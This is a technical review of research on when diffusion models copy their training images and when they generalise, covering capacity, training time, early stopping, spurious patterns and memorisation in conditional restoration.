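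Given a label, the best denoiser for the training set averages only over the images that share it. If 1,000 labels are spread over 5,000 images, each label leaves about five candidates. A unique label leaves one, so the network no longer has to work out from the noisy input which image to return. In the terms used earlier, the label lengthens the latent code by up to log₂ 50,000, or about 16 bits, which adds very little information about the images but is enough to tell them apart.

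This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the capacity explanation. EDM generated no copies when trained on 50,000 images without labels, yet almost the same network could reproduce a large share of them when trained with labels. The unlabelled network must therefore have had room for much more than it copied. The labelled network has some extra weights, because it learns a list of numbers for each label, much as the original GLO learned a code for each image. But these lists seem unlikely to contain most of the content of the reproduced images.

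### Comparing the losses of two denoisers

A network with room for most of its training images might still generalise if that gives a lower training loss. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) make this idea precise in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* by comparing two simple denoisers, one that stores as many training examples as the model has room for and one that uses the true distribution. They predict that a trained model will memorise if the first denoiser has the lower training loss, and generalise otherwise.

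They tested the hypothesis on artificial data, where they could calculate both losses. The data come from K Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, all with the same variance v in every direction. The training set has N points. The model is the ideal denoiser for a mixture of M clusters, and training adjusts the centres of these clusters and their shared variance. M therefore measures the model's capacity. If M equals K, the model can match the true clusters. If M equals N, it can copy every training point by putting a cluster of zero width on each one.

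For values of M in between, the storing denoiser memorises M of the N points and ignores the rest. Buchanan and colleagues calculate how far each denoiser's loss is above the lowest possible training loss. When d is large and the clusters are well separated, the results are approximately

generalising denoiser: dv / (ψv + 1),

storing denoiser: C(1 − M/N)dv, with C between 1 and 2.

ψ is the signal-to-noise ratio of the input. The generalising denoiser improves as the noise falls, because a clearer input shows more precisely where the point lies within its cluster. The storing denoiser is nearly perfect on the points it has stored, but it returns the wrong point for the other N − M, however clear the input is.

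For example, if v is 1 and signal and noise are equally strong (ψ = 1), the generalising denoiser's extra loss is d/2. Storing gives a lower loss only if the model can store more than half the training points when C is 1, or three quarters when C is 2. At ψ = 9, the extra loss from generalising falls to d/10, and storing is better only if the model can store more than 90% of the points when C is 1, or 95% when C is 2. The training loss combines many noise levels, so the overall crossover depends on how they are weighted, but in every case it is a fixed fraction of N.

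Buchanan and colleagues then trained denoisers with many combinations of N, d and K. For each combination, they found the smallest M at which at least half of the generated points were copies. This transition came when M was about four fifths of N, and their formula predicted it to within one or two clusters on average, including in settings held out for testing.

The match is less impressive than it sounds, because they chose the weighting of the noise levels to fit the observed transitions instead of using the weighting from training. The theory predicted that the crossover would be proportional to N, but the figure of four fifths came from the fit. The same fraction does work in the held-out settings, across different amounts of data, dimensions and numbers of clusters.

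They also generated coloured pictures of clothes from a small set of templates, and saw a similar transition. These pictures are still much simpler than photographs, and a U-Net has no obvious equivalent of M. But if the hypothesis carries over to real images, a network that could store 70% of its training set would still generalise, as long as learning the distribution gave a lower loss than storing only part of the set.

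### Repeated images that are not in the training set

The transition from copying to generalising may also produce images that are neither copies nor properly new. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, looked for such images because similar outputs occur in associative memories, an older kind of neural network that stores patterns and retrieves them from damaged versions. A classical associative memory with n neurons can store about 0.14n random patterns. As it fills up, it begins to produce spurious patterns, which it never stored and which are often mixtures of stored ones.

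An associative memory retrieves a pattern by moving downhill on an energy function, whose low points are the stored patterns. The ideal denoiser for a finite training set has a matching energy,

E(x) = −2σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²),

where the xᵢ are the training images and σ is the noise level. For the two one-pixel images at +1 and −1 in the last section, this function has a single low point at 0 when σ is above 1, and two low points when σ is below 1. An ideal denoiser always separates the two images once the noise is low enough. A trained network that failed to do so could return 0 again and again, although 0 is not in the training set.

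Pham sorted generated images into three groups. A memorised image is close to a training image. A spurious image is not close to any training image but has a near-duplicate among the other generated images. A generalised image has no near-duplicate in either set. To find duplicates, Pham generated four times as many images as the training set contained and repeated this for 38 training-set sizes.

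On both CIFAR-10 and LSUN churches, memorised images became rarer and generalised images more common as the training set grew. Spurious images were a small share of the total, and this share peaked at the boundary between memorisation and generalisation. For churches, the peak came at 4,896 training images. One spurious CIFAR-10 image showed an aeroplane with a large wing that its nearest training images lacked. A model trained on pictures of clothes repeatedly produced a shirt with one sleeve, although the shirts in its training set had two sleeves or none.

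Pham also trained networks of three widths on each dataset. Wider networks needed larger training sets to switch from copying to generalising, as the capacity explanation predicts. The peak in spurious images also shifted to larger training sets as width increased.

Spurious patterns reduce diversity but are not copies of training images, so the memorised fraction doesn't include them. They resemble the duplicate faces that Arora and Zhang found in GANs, since those faces were not training images either. As with Arora and Zhang's birthday test, the result depends on how many images are generated. When Pham doubled the number, more spurious patterns turned up near the peak. The thresholds for near-duplicates were also set partly by eye. Pham considers spurious patterns an early sign of generalisation but does not claim to have shown that they cause it.

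### Generalising with every training image stored

In *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) studied denoisers that can generalise even though they have every training image available in full. These denoisers compute each output pixel from a restricted view of the noisy input, such as a small patch around that pixel. Otherwise they work like the best denoiser for a finite training set, weighting each training image by how likely it is to be the source of the patch.

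If the patch identifies one training image, the denoiser returns that image's pixel. If many training images could have produced the patch, it returns an average over them. Hunt and colleagues show that the transition between memorising and generalising occurs where the mutual information between the patch and the clean image equals the logarithm of the number of training images. Mutual information measures how much the patch reveals about the image. With 50,000 training images, the denoiser memorises if the patch provides more than 15.6 bits and generalises if it provides less.

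The toy images with three frequency bands give a rough illustration, using the earlier formula for the bits that noise leaves about each band.

| Noise σ | Bands in view | Bits in the view | Training-set size at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All three | 6.2 | about 74 |
| 1 | All three | 3.7 | about 13 |
| 1 | Coarse only | 2.0 | about 4 |
| 4 | All three | 0.7 | fewer than 2 |

More noise, a narrower view and more training images all favour generalisation because they make the source harder to identify. Every extra bit in the view doubles the number of training images needed to prevent copying. As the sampler removes noise, a patch of fixed size reveals more about the source, so the patch has to shrink for the denoiser to keep generalising.

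Hunt and colleagues checked where the transition occurs on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA faces, both at 32 by 32 pixels, using 5 by 5 patches. The denoiser's uncertainty about the source image followed the predicted pattern. The test was less exact than on artificial data because, for these photographs, they could calculate only an upper bound on the mutual information, using a Gaussian approximation.

Their denoisers also resemble real networks, at least early in training. Given the same starting noise, they predicted the individual images that U-Nets and diffusion transformers would generate, with an r² of about 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match) when the networks had trained for 10 to 30 passes through the data. The agreement then slowly declined, perhaps because the networks learned to use more of the image than a local patch.

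A denoiser can therefore generalise even if it has enough capacity to store every training image perfectly, as long as each part of it works from too little information to identify a training image. This condition doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Larger networks may copy more partly because they are better at combining information from across the whole image, but the experiments on network size don't separate this effect from that of greater storage.

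### Which images a model copies first

In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion models memorise typical training images before unusual ones. This may be because the network has trained on the features of typical images many times. The opposite order could also have been expected, because unusual images have the largest errors once the network has learned the common patterns.

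Most of their experiments used artificial strings of 16 symbols. A set of rules expands one starting symbol into two, each of those into two more, and so on for four levels. Every symbol has four possible expansions, and at one level some expansions are more common than others. The training set had 20,000 distinct strings out of about 6.4 billion possible.

Network width had a very large effect on copying. At a width of 4,096, more than 95% of the generated strings were copies within 4,000 passes through the data. At a width of 256, barely 10% were copies after 100,000 passes.

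Models copied strings made of common parts earlier in training than strings made of rare parts. Repetition can't explain this, since no string occurred twice. The difference disappeared when the unequal frequencies were at the top level of the rules. Training sets with more rare strings also took longer to memorise.

Shortly before they copied whole strings, the networks began to produce too many common parts and too few rare ones. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call this "slop". They suggest that the networks were storing training examples in neurons that had supported the rarer rules. The shift towards common parts lasted longer in smaller networks, so choosing a small network to avoid copying may reduce diversity in another way.

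They repeated the test on 10,000 CelebA faces, using labels such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick" to estimate how typical each face was. Copies rose to 29% of the images generated by a network with 109 million parameters, which on average copied typical faces earlier. A network with 63 million parameters started copying later and had a longer period in which it generated too many typical faces. Its FID got worse during this period, but the larger network's FID showed no such warning sign.

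Van den Burg and Williams seem to have found the opposite in VAEs, where improbable faces had high memorisation scores more often. However, a typical face is fairly probable even when it is left out of training, so its score can be low even if the model copies it, while a rare face can have a high score long before the model generates it.

The newer result is about the order in which a network copies its training images. Continued training added rarer strings to those copied, so the early copies may not show what a network would hold once its capacity was full. To find that out, researchers would need to train networks of several sizes until each network's set of copied images stopped changing, then compare the sets.

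### Bits per parameter

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is for language models. A rough calculation from Gu and colleagues' results, counting each uncompressed picture as 24,576 bits, shows that the image experiments do not provide an equivalent.

| Network | Parameters | Images copied | Uncompressed bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 blocks per resolution | 138 million | 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
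| Width 320 | 219 million | about 5,000 | 0.6 |
| EDM with unique labels | about 56 million | about 32,500 | 14 |

The last row assumes that the 65% of generated images that were copies correspond to 65% of the training set. It also leaves out the weights added for the labels. The result is well above 3.6, which is possible because photographs compress well and a near-copy doesn't have to match every pixel. The values in the other rows may be low because it is hard to pick out the right image without a label.

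The artificial strings raise a similar doubt about the smallest network in that study. Specifying one of 6.4 billion strings takes about 33 bits, so 20,000 of them take about 650,000 bits. The network of width 256 has about 1.6 million parameters, judging by how the number of parameters grows with width. At 3.6 bits each, they could store almost 6 million bits, about nine times as much as the strings require. Either these diffusion models store far less per parameter than language models do, or the smallest network had enough capacity but was very slow to use it.

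Training diffusion models on images of random pixels, as Morris and colleagues trained language models on random strings, would give a more direct measurement.

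## Large diffusion models stopped before they copy

The main objection to the capacity explanation is that a network large enough to memorise its whole training set may still generate new images if training ends before it has done so. Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models with about 500 million parameters on parts of CIFAR-10. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the rate for language models, such a network could hold 1.8 billion bits, while all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take up 1.2 billion bits uncompressed. Yet when they trained one of these models on 16,384 images and stopped early enough, it generated new images with an FID of 5.4 and no copies.

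### Two training times

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured when a model starts to generate good images and when it starts to copy. They trained a U-Net with 4 million parameters on 128 to 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces of 32 by 32 pixels. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 faces, computed the FID and counted copies using the one-third distance rule.

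Good samples appeared after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. A step is one adjustment of the weights, here based on a batch of up to 512 images. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, or about 310,000 steps for 1,024 faces and 2.5 million for 8,192. The model trained on 1,024 faces produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but at 1.62 million steps 47% of its images were copies. It probably had room for all the faces from the start, since they take up 8.4 million bits uncompressed and a network of this size could hold about 14 million bits at the language-model rate.

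By this rule, with about 330 training images the network starts to copy just as it learns to generate good new faces. With fewer images, it starts to copy first. With more, there is a period in which it generates good new faces without copying, and each added image lengthens that period. Stopping training during this period is called early stopping.

The training and test losses also separated at a time proportional to the number of images, always somewhat before copies appeared. Loss on a held-out set therefore gives some warning of copying, although Buchanan and colleagues point out that overfitting is not directly connected to memorisation.

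How often the network trains on each image does not by itself determine when it starts copying. Repetition was a possible explanation because, with batches of 512, 300 steps per image is about 150,000 passes through the data for any set of at least 512 images. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by training on sets of 128 to 512 faces and using the whole set in every step. After a given number of steps, the network had seen each face equally often whatever the size of the set, but larger sets still took proportionally longer to copy.

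They also varied the network's width, producing models with 0.26 to 16 million parameters. Doubling the width roughly halved both the time to generate good faces and the time to start copying, so the training-set size at which the two times coincide stayed about the same for all but the narrowest network.

### Why copying takes longer with more data

To explain the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a much simpler denoiser, a random-features network, whose training they could solve exactly. The argument goes as follows:

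1. The network has two layers. The first computes p random features of the noisy image and never changes. Training adjusts only the second layer, which combines the features into an output.
2. The output is linear in the trainable weights and the loss is a squared error. Training therefore splits into independent directions, and the error along each one shrinks as e^(−λτ), where τ is training time and λ is the speed for that direction.
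3. The speeds depend on how the features vary together over the noisy training images. If there are many more features than images, and many more images than the d pixels in each image, the directions that affect the loss form two groups. The fast group depends only on the covariance of the whole population of images, and its speeds don't change with the number of training images n. The slow group depends on the particular training images, and its speeds are proportional to d/n.
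4. Training therefore finishes first with what any sample of images would have taught the network. Fitting the particular training set takes a time proportional to n.

Suppose the fast speed is 1 and there are 100 images per pixel, which makes the slow speed 0.01. At time 5, 0.7% of the fast error remains, compared with 95% of the slow error. The slow error doesn't fall to 0.7% until time 500. With ten times as many images, 61% of the slow error would remain at time 500.

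A real U-Net may generalise before it copies because the copying denoiser is an irregular function. At low noise, its output jumps from one training image to another as the input moves between them. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before abrupt ones, which is known as spectral bias, and the smooth function they learn first is close to the ideal denoiser for the whole population.

The random-features model covers a single noise level and cannot learn new features. Favero and colleagues say the proportional relationship is still hard to explain for deep networks.

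### The same delay in other models

Favero and colleagues trained their large CIFAR-10 models on 2,048 to 16,384 images, for 262,144 steps each. The number of steps before copying began was again roughly proportional to the size of the training set. By the end of training, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones.

The model with the largest set had made only about 2,000 passes through its data by then, compared with the 150,000 that Bonnaire's network needed. The optimiser is probably one reason. Favero and colleagues used Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, while Bonnaire and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum. When Bonnaire and colleagues tried Adam on artificial data, both times fell to far fewer steps. So the proportional delay holds across models, but the figure of 300 steps per image does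 not.

The pattern also appeared in a text diffusion model with 165 million parameters and in Stable Diffusion, which Favero and colleagues fine-tuned on 8,192 captioned images. After 8,192 steps, Stable Diffusion's outputs were about as varied as the dataset. By the end of training, their similarity to the nearest training image had doubled.

In another experiment they trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces and compared their outputs throughout training. From the same starting noise, the two networks generated nearly identical faces until the losses separated. After that, each network's faces became more like those in its own training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had found such agreement only with far larger sets, but they compared networks at the end of training. Part of the apparent effect of dataset size may therefore be due to training time.

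Agreement did not mean that the faces were good. Favero and colleagues studied what a network has learned by the time it starts to copy, using artificial strings built by several levels of rules. The lowest level determines which symbols can stand side by side, and the highest determines how the whole string fits together. In one case, with 16 symbols and three expansions for each, the number of strings needed to learn the rules up to level ℓ grew roughly as 16 × 3^(ℓ+1), which gives 432 for level 2, 1,296 for level 3 and 11,664 for level 5.

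When trained on 1,024 strings, the network learned the lower levels one after another and then began to copy. Before it copied, its strings were plausible locally but inconsistent as a whole, and Favero and colleagues suggest that the faces generated early in training had the same fault. Errors at levels 4 and 5 fell only once copying had started, because copied strings obey all the rules. A network trained on 16,384 strings from a simpler set of rules learned every level before it copied any string.

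### Larger models copy sooner and generate better images

Marion and Wu tested these ideas on CIFAR-10 with models of 3, 8, 26, 93 and 201 million parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 images. They took the point where training and test loss separated as the onset of memorisation, and counted copies using their 0.6 similarity threshold. They measured fidelity by the sliced Wasserstein distance between generated and real images. To compute it, they projected the Inception features of both sets onto many lines and measured how far apart the two sets of values were on each line.

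| Change | Onset of memorisation | Best fidelity before onset |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Larger model | Sooner | Better |
| Larger batch | Sooner, in proportion | Worse |
| Higher learning rate | Less of a speed-up than in proportion | Better |

Doubling the model and halving the training set both make copying start earlier, but a larger model improves fidelity while a smaller training set worsens it. The ratio of capacity to data is therefore not all that matters. Marion and Wu conclude that capacity alone can't explain how these models generalise.

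Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, found a similar benefit over a wider range of sizes. They trained U-Nets with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on 2,048 CelebA faces, using eight fixed noisy versions of each. They stopped each network at its lowest test loss, and this loss fell steadily as the networks grew. Large networks stopped early always did better than small ones trained to the end. The FID of the stopped networks, however, got worse over part of the size range before improving again. Urfin and colleagues suspect that choosing the stopping point by FID instead would prevent this.

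The effect of batch size is harder to reconcile with Bonnaire's whole-set experiment. Marion and Wu used batches of 16 to 128 images, and doubling the batch size roughly halved the number of steps before memorisation, as would happen if memorisation depended on the number of passes through the training set. Perhaps a larger batch speeds up learning only while batches are small and each step is noisy. Bonnaire's batches contained the whole training set, so their steps had no such noise.

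### Why FID misses the change and the test loss detects it

Comparing FID on training and test images did not reveal when Marion and Wu's models turned to copying, just as it had not for GLO. The sliced Wasserstein distance missed the change too. Marion and Wu explain this by the triangle inequality, which applies to any true distance, including the square root of FID:

|distance(generated, train) − distance(generated, test)| ≤ distance(train, test).

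If the training and test sets are 2 apart and the generated images are 10 from the training set, the generated images must be between 8 and 12 from the test set. The real training and test sets are much closer together than in this example, so the difference between the generated images' distances to the two sets has to be small whatever the model does.

Unlike FID, the denoising loss compares each output with one particular image. For example, a training set of single-pixel images with brightness values 0, 3, 5 and 6 has the same mean (3.5) and variance (5.25) as a test set with values 1, 2, 4 and 7. If brightness is the only feature, a generator that replays the training set has an FID of exactly zero against both sets. Given the same values with a tiny amount of noise added, the best denoiser for the training set recovers every training value with almost no error. But it turns 1 into 0,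 2 into 3, 4 into 3 or 5, and 7 into 6, so its squared error is 1 on every test image.

However, test loss is a poor guide to how good the images look, so Marion and Wu found no single measure that separates novelty from fidelity.

In a typical run with 2,048 images, the distances to the training and test sets unexpectedly fell, rose and then fell again. Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this bump, because it would have made the two distances diverge. During the middle phase, the model had a low training loss but generated images far from the real distribution. Choosing the point with the lowest FID could therefore select a model that copies. The bump did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet, and in Favero's run with 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, FID fell until copying began and then gradually rose.

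Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, describe a similar middle phase in a kernel model, a mathematical approximation to very wide networks. Their denoiser first learns the covariance of the images. It then reduces its training loss towards zero by adding narrow corrections around each training image, and loses the covariance it had learned. The sampler almost never comes near those corrections, so its output matches neither the real distribution nor the training set. Copying begins only after much longer training. The middle phase could be related to Marion and Wu's bump, but the kernel model can produce only Gaussian images before it copies, and these are far simpler than photographs.

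### Whether early stopping costs detail

If a network learns coarse structure before fine detail, stopping it early might leave the detail unfinished. A linear denoiser shows why this order is plausible. Take an image component of variance v, add noise of variance σ², and let a be the share of the noisy component that the denoiser keeps. The expected squared error is (1 − a)²v + a²σ². If a starts at zero and training follows the gradient, then after time τ

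a = v/(v + σ²) · (1 − e^(−2(v + σ²)τ)).

Each band's learning speed is proportional to v + σ², where v is the band's variance and σ² is the noise variance. For the toy images, with variances of 16, 4 and 1 in their coarse, middle and fine bands, noise of variance 0.25 gives relative speeds of 16.25, 4.25 and 1.25, so the fine band takes 13 times as long to learn as the coarse one. With noise of variance 16, the speeds are 32, 20 and 17, and the fine band takes less than twice as long. The coarse-to-fine order is therefore most pronounced at low noise, where the denoiser restores fine detail.

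In images of faces, the strong components describe coarse shape and the weak ones fine texture, according to *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025). Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues proved that their kernel model also learns the strongest components first. Bonnaire and colleagues discuss a different spectral bias, which concerns how abruptly the denoiser's output changes with its input. The two are separate because a denoiser's output can change smoothly with its input and still be full of fine texture.

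Marion and Wu considered a related hypothesis to explain the bump in FID, citing *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) among the work behind it. The hypothesis is that networks learn to remove heavy noise, which determines the layout, before light noise, which determines the detail. Marion and Wu found no meaningful pattern when they split the training and test losses by noise level.

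This is evidence against the idea that a network learns one noise level after another, at least on CIFAR-10. It does not rule out the order in the equation, which concerns coarse and fine components at the same noise level. Splitting the denoising error by spatial frequency, at one low noise level and at many points during training, would test that order directly. Noise level does seem to matter for overfitting. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) found in *Beyond Sample Copying* that the gap between training and validation loss opened at intermediate noise levels.

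How much early stopping reduces image quality also depends on the number of training images. In Bonnaire's experiments, FID stayed flat after 100,000 steps, so stopping at any point between then and the onset of copying caused no loss measurable by FID, though faces of 32 by 32 pixels contain little fine texture to lose. Marion and Wu's models trained on 2,048 images produced varied but poor pictures before they copied, while those trained on 16,384 produced better ones. With too few images, copying begins before the model has learned enough, so stopping earlier can't help. Favero's results on artificial strings suggest that the output at that point may lack overall consistency as well as detail.

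A model stopped before its first copy may still have memorised some of its training data. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that networks trained on their artificial strings began to memorise parts of training examples before any complete copy was detectable.

### What capacity still explains

Bonnaire and colleagues also report a result that favours the capacity explanation. Above a certain number of training images, which depends on the network and the data, a model doesn't copy them however long it trains, because it cannot represent a denoiser that reproduces them. The 4-million-parameter network trained on 32,768 faces still had similar training and test losses after 11 million steps, although by the rule of 300 steps per image, copying would begin at 9.8 million. If that network stores as many bits per parameter as language models do, it has room for about 440 bits per face, about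 a twentieth of the uncompressed size.

Their estimates of this threshold for networks of other widths are less reliable, because they rest on 2 million steps of training. By the same rule, a network of width 32 would have begun copying by that point only if its training set had fewer than about 6,700 faces. With a larger set, it would not yet produce copies, even if it had the capacity to memorise the set.

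The experiments on effective model memorisation also support the capacity explanation. Gu and colleagues trained for 40,000 passes over every set, so larger sets received proportionally more steps. Copying still declined sharply as the sets grew. A delay proportional to set size would not explain this decline, because copying would then have begun after the same number of passes for every set. However, Marion and Wu found that copies also accumulate more slowly with larger sets, even after adjusting for the later onset, so longer training might have narrowed the difference.

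Under both explanations, the denoiser with the lowest possible training loss copies the training data, and a network needs both enough capacity and enough training to get close to it. Urfin and colleagues observed the effect of capacity by training networks for 2 million steps without early stopping. As network size increased, test loss first fell, then rose to a peak and settled above its earlier minimum, while the denoisers came closer and closer to the one that copies.

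Researchers disagree about whether training time or model capacity is the limit that matters in practice. Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that the limit is time, because larger datasets delay copying until no reasonable training budget would reach it. This is convincing for Favero's CIFAR-10 models, which had ample capacity and did copy when training continued. It is harder to tell which limit matters for the largest systems. At the language-model rate of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images would have room for only 3.6 bits per image, so it could not store them all even with unlimited training.

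Neither limit rules out copying individual images. Bonnaire and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial models reproduce part of their training data, despite very large training sets.

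## Restoring images from low-resolution or noisy versions

Diffusion models can also restore damaged pictures. The denoiser receives the damaged picture, called the condition, along with the noisy image it is cleaning up. The condition stays the same throughout sampling, but different random noise can lead to different restorations.

Restoration is a good test of detail because the degraded image fixes the coarse content. Shrinking a greyscale picture from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 replaces each block of 16 pixels with its average. The 64 averages leave 960 of the picture's 1,024 degrees of freedom undetermined, and those hold the fine detail. *Understanding Degradation with Vision Language Model* (2026) uses the same split, computing the fixed part directly from the degraded image and filling in the rest with a diffusion model.

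A model restoring a degraded image has to supply the missing part from its weights, so comparing how well it restores training images and test images is a direct test for memorisation. In an early example, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) masked 60% of the pixels in the centre of a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird. A model trained on that picture could fill in the missing part correctly, but a model trained without it could not.

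### What perfect training would produce

*Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies models in which each training condition belongs to a single training image and every test condition is new. Class labels such as "dog" don't fit this setup, because many images share them.

When each condition has only one training image, the denoiser with the lowest training loss returns that image, whatever the noise. *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best denoiser is undefined for new conditions, because the training loss is computed only on conditions in the training set. A network's output for a new condition depends on how smoothly its output changes between the conditions it was trained on. A restoration model could therefore copy every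 training image and still produce new images from new conditions.

Kim and Lee found that widening such a model's network can make the average of its restorations of a new condition more accurate, while the restorations vary less than the real images that fit the condition. They call this malign generalisation.

Suppose a coarse picture is equally compatible with a fine detail of strength +1 or −1. A correct model would return each value half the time, while a model with extreme malign generalisation would return 0 every time. The second model scores better on squared error because that measure penalises misplaced detail more than missing detail.

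The name plays on benign overfitting, in which a network fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts well on new data. Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models*, prove that a diffusion model can't have both a very low training loss and a very low test loss unless the training set grows exponentially with the data's intrinsic dimension. In Kim and Lee's model, overfitting seems benign for the average restoration, but it harms the variety of restorations.

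### How a wider network loses variety

Kim and Lee derive this result for a random-features network, the kind of model that Bonnaire and colleagues used to explain training times. The argument runs as follows:

1. The clean image x is a linear function of the condition y plus a Gaussian remainder. The condition explains a share c² of the variance in the directions it covers and nothing in the others. Setting c to 1 with partial coverage gives an idealised version of super-resolution, and full coverage with c below 1 gives denoising.
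2. The network receives the condition and the noisy image together.
3. During training, the noise on an image keeps changing, while its condition and the clean target stay the same. The network can hit the target every time only by ignoring the noisy image and relying on the condition.
4. The training loss, plus a small penalty on large weights, is proportional to the average sensitivity of the output to the noisy image. In this network, one matrix governs both the training loss and the linear part of that sensitivity for new conditions. A network that learns to ignore the noisy image on its training set therefore ignores it elsewhere too.
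5. For a given condition, only the noisy image can make one prediction differ from another. As the network's width grows without limit, the variance of its predictions falls to zero. Their average becomes as accurate as ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, that predicts x from y alone.

The error of the average peaks when the number of random features is close to the number of training images, then declines as more features are added. The theory covers a single denoising step, but Kim and Lee saw the same trends when they ran the full sampling process with these networks.

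### New faces from CelebA

To test the theory on photographs, Kim and Lee trained U-Nets on 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces of 32 by 32 pixels. Some models restored faces from versions of 8 by 8, 4 by 4 or 2 by 2 pixels. Others restored faces from full-size versions with added noise of standard deviation 0.1, 0.4 or 2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The networks had widths of 16 to 128. Each model trained for 200,000 steps, or about 3,100 passes through the faces, and Kim and Lee repeated every setting with three random seeds.

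When the conditions came from test faces, the models almost never copied training images. The share of copies stayed below 0.2% in every setting except the widest network with 2 by 2 conditions, where it was 1.9%. A 2 by 2 condition consists of only four numbers, so a test condition can easily be close to a training condition.

The restorations of each test face became more alike as the networks grew. In a second set of experiments, with 8,192 training faces, widening the networks from 16 to 128 cut the variance by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 for most conditions. The variance fell only about threefold for 2 by 2 conditions, and it levelled off at width 64 for the heaviest noise.

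Kim and Lee also averaged 64 restorations of each test face and measured the error between this average and the original. With 32,768 training faces, the error rose slightly around the width where the U-Nets began copying training faces and fell at larger widths, much as in the theory. They did not measure sharpness, so it is unclear whether the U-Nets produce a smooth average of the possible faces, as the theory predicts, or one sharp guess. The power spectrum of the restored faces would help to tell which.

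### Copies of training faces

Conditions made from training faces gave very different results. Kim and Lee counted copies with the one-third distance rule, and at width 32 they found these memorised fractions:

| Low-resolution condition | Memorised fraction | Noisy condition | Memorised fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 pixels | 91% | Noise of 0.1 | 97% |
| 4 by 4 pixels | 19% | Noise of 0.4 | 45% |
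| 2 by 2 pixels | 0% | Noise of 2 | 3% |

Width had a similarly large effect. With 8 by 8 conditions, the memorised fraction was 12% at width 16, 91% at width 32 and 99% at width 64. With noise of 0.1, it was 52%, 97% and 99% at the same widths.

These fractions probably include some restorations that involve no memorisation, because a good restoration should be close to the original whether or not the model has stored it. A restoration that differs from the original by 0.03 per pixel and from the next most similar training face by 0.1 counts as a copy under the rule, even if the model only removed noise. The low rates for test faces don't rule this out, because Kim and Lee compared those restorations with the training set, which doesn't contain the test originals. Adding each test original to the comparison would show how often a good restoration meets the rule without memorisation.

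The effect of training-set size is better evidence of memorisation. At width 16 with 8 by 8 conditions, the memorised fraction was 96% for models trained on 8,192 faces and 12% for models trained on 32,768. With noise of 0.4, it was 69% for the smaller set and zero for the larger. If the models relied on general knowledge of faces, training on more faces should not make them restore their training faces less accurately.

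It is less clear whether the limit was storage or training time. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with 8,192 faces made four times as many passes through their data as those with the larger set. Wider networks also tend to start copying sooner. Training the narrow networks for much longer on the larger set would help to show which limit applied.

### Why a more informative condition raises copying

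Kim and Lee's theory has a simple formula for the training loss when the network and the training set are both large. It is the average, over all directions in the image, of

a²ρv / (h + a²ρv).

Here v is the variance that the condition leaves unexplained in a given direction. The noisy image is the clean image scaled by a, plus noise of variance h, and ρ is roughly the share of the training set that the network has not yet fitted. A loss of zero means perfect copying.

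When the noise is light (a² = 0.98, h = 0.02) and the network has fitted half of its training set, the loss is 0.96 if the condition explains none of the variance (v = 1). The loss falls to 0.71 if the condition leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained in every direction, and to 0.20 if it leaves a hundredth.

In this theory, a better condition leaves less of each image for the network to supply, so the same amount of fitting brings the output closer to the original. A better condition doesn't help the network fit more of the training set, because ρ doesn't depend on the condition. Kim and Lee acknowledge that, in the idealised version of super-resolution, memorisation would be the same at every resolution if they counted only the part of the image missing from the condition. They count the whole image because a copy reproduces all of it.

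With real photographs, the condition probably also helps by identifying the image, as random labels did in Gu and colleagues' experiments. Fifteen bits are enough to identify one of 32,768 faces. Four grey levels could in principle provide them, but many faces have nearly the same four averages, so a network would have to respond very differently to tiny changes in the condition. The 64 averages in an 8 by 8 condition separate the faces much better. The theory doesn't capture this advantage, because it assumes that the number of values in the condition grows in proportion to the image size.

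### Images that ordinary sampling misses

The networks in the table have the same design and number of weights whatever their condition. A width-32 network that copies nothing with 2 by 2 conditions is therefore large enough to reproduce most of its training faces with better conditions. A similar network that seems free of memorisation when sampled without a condition could also have unused capacity. But Kim and Lee trained a separate network for each kind of condition, so the result doesn't show that the first network's weights contain those faces.

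Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, looked for hidden copies of training images in a single set of weights. They took generated images, added a little noise, denoised them, and repeated the cycle hundreds of times. For one unconditional model trained on 4,096 CelebA faces, 0.1% of images were copies in ordinary sampling, but more than 30% were copies after 500 cycles. Copies also appeared in models whose ordinary samples contained none.

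The proposed explanation is that training forms a basin around some training images, a region where denoising leads back to the same image. Early in training, sampling from pure noise rarely ends in one of these basins, but repeated small changes to an image can eventually move it into one. A denoiser trained on 1,024 faces began to treat training and held-out images differently after 65,000 steps, and the first copies appeared in ordinary samples at 90,000.

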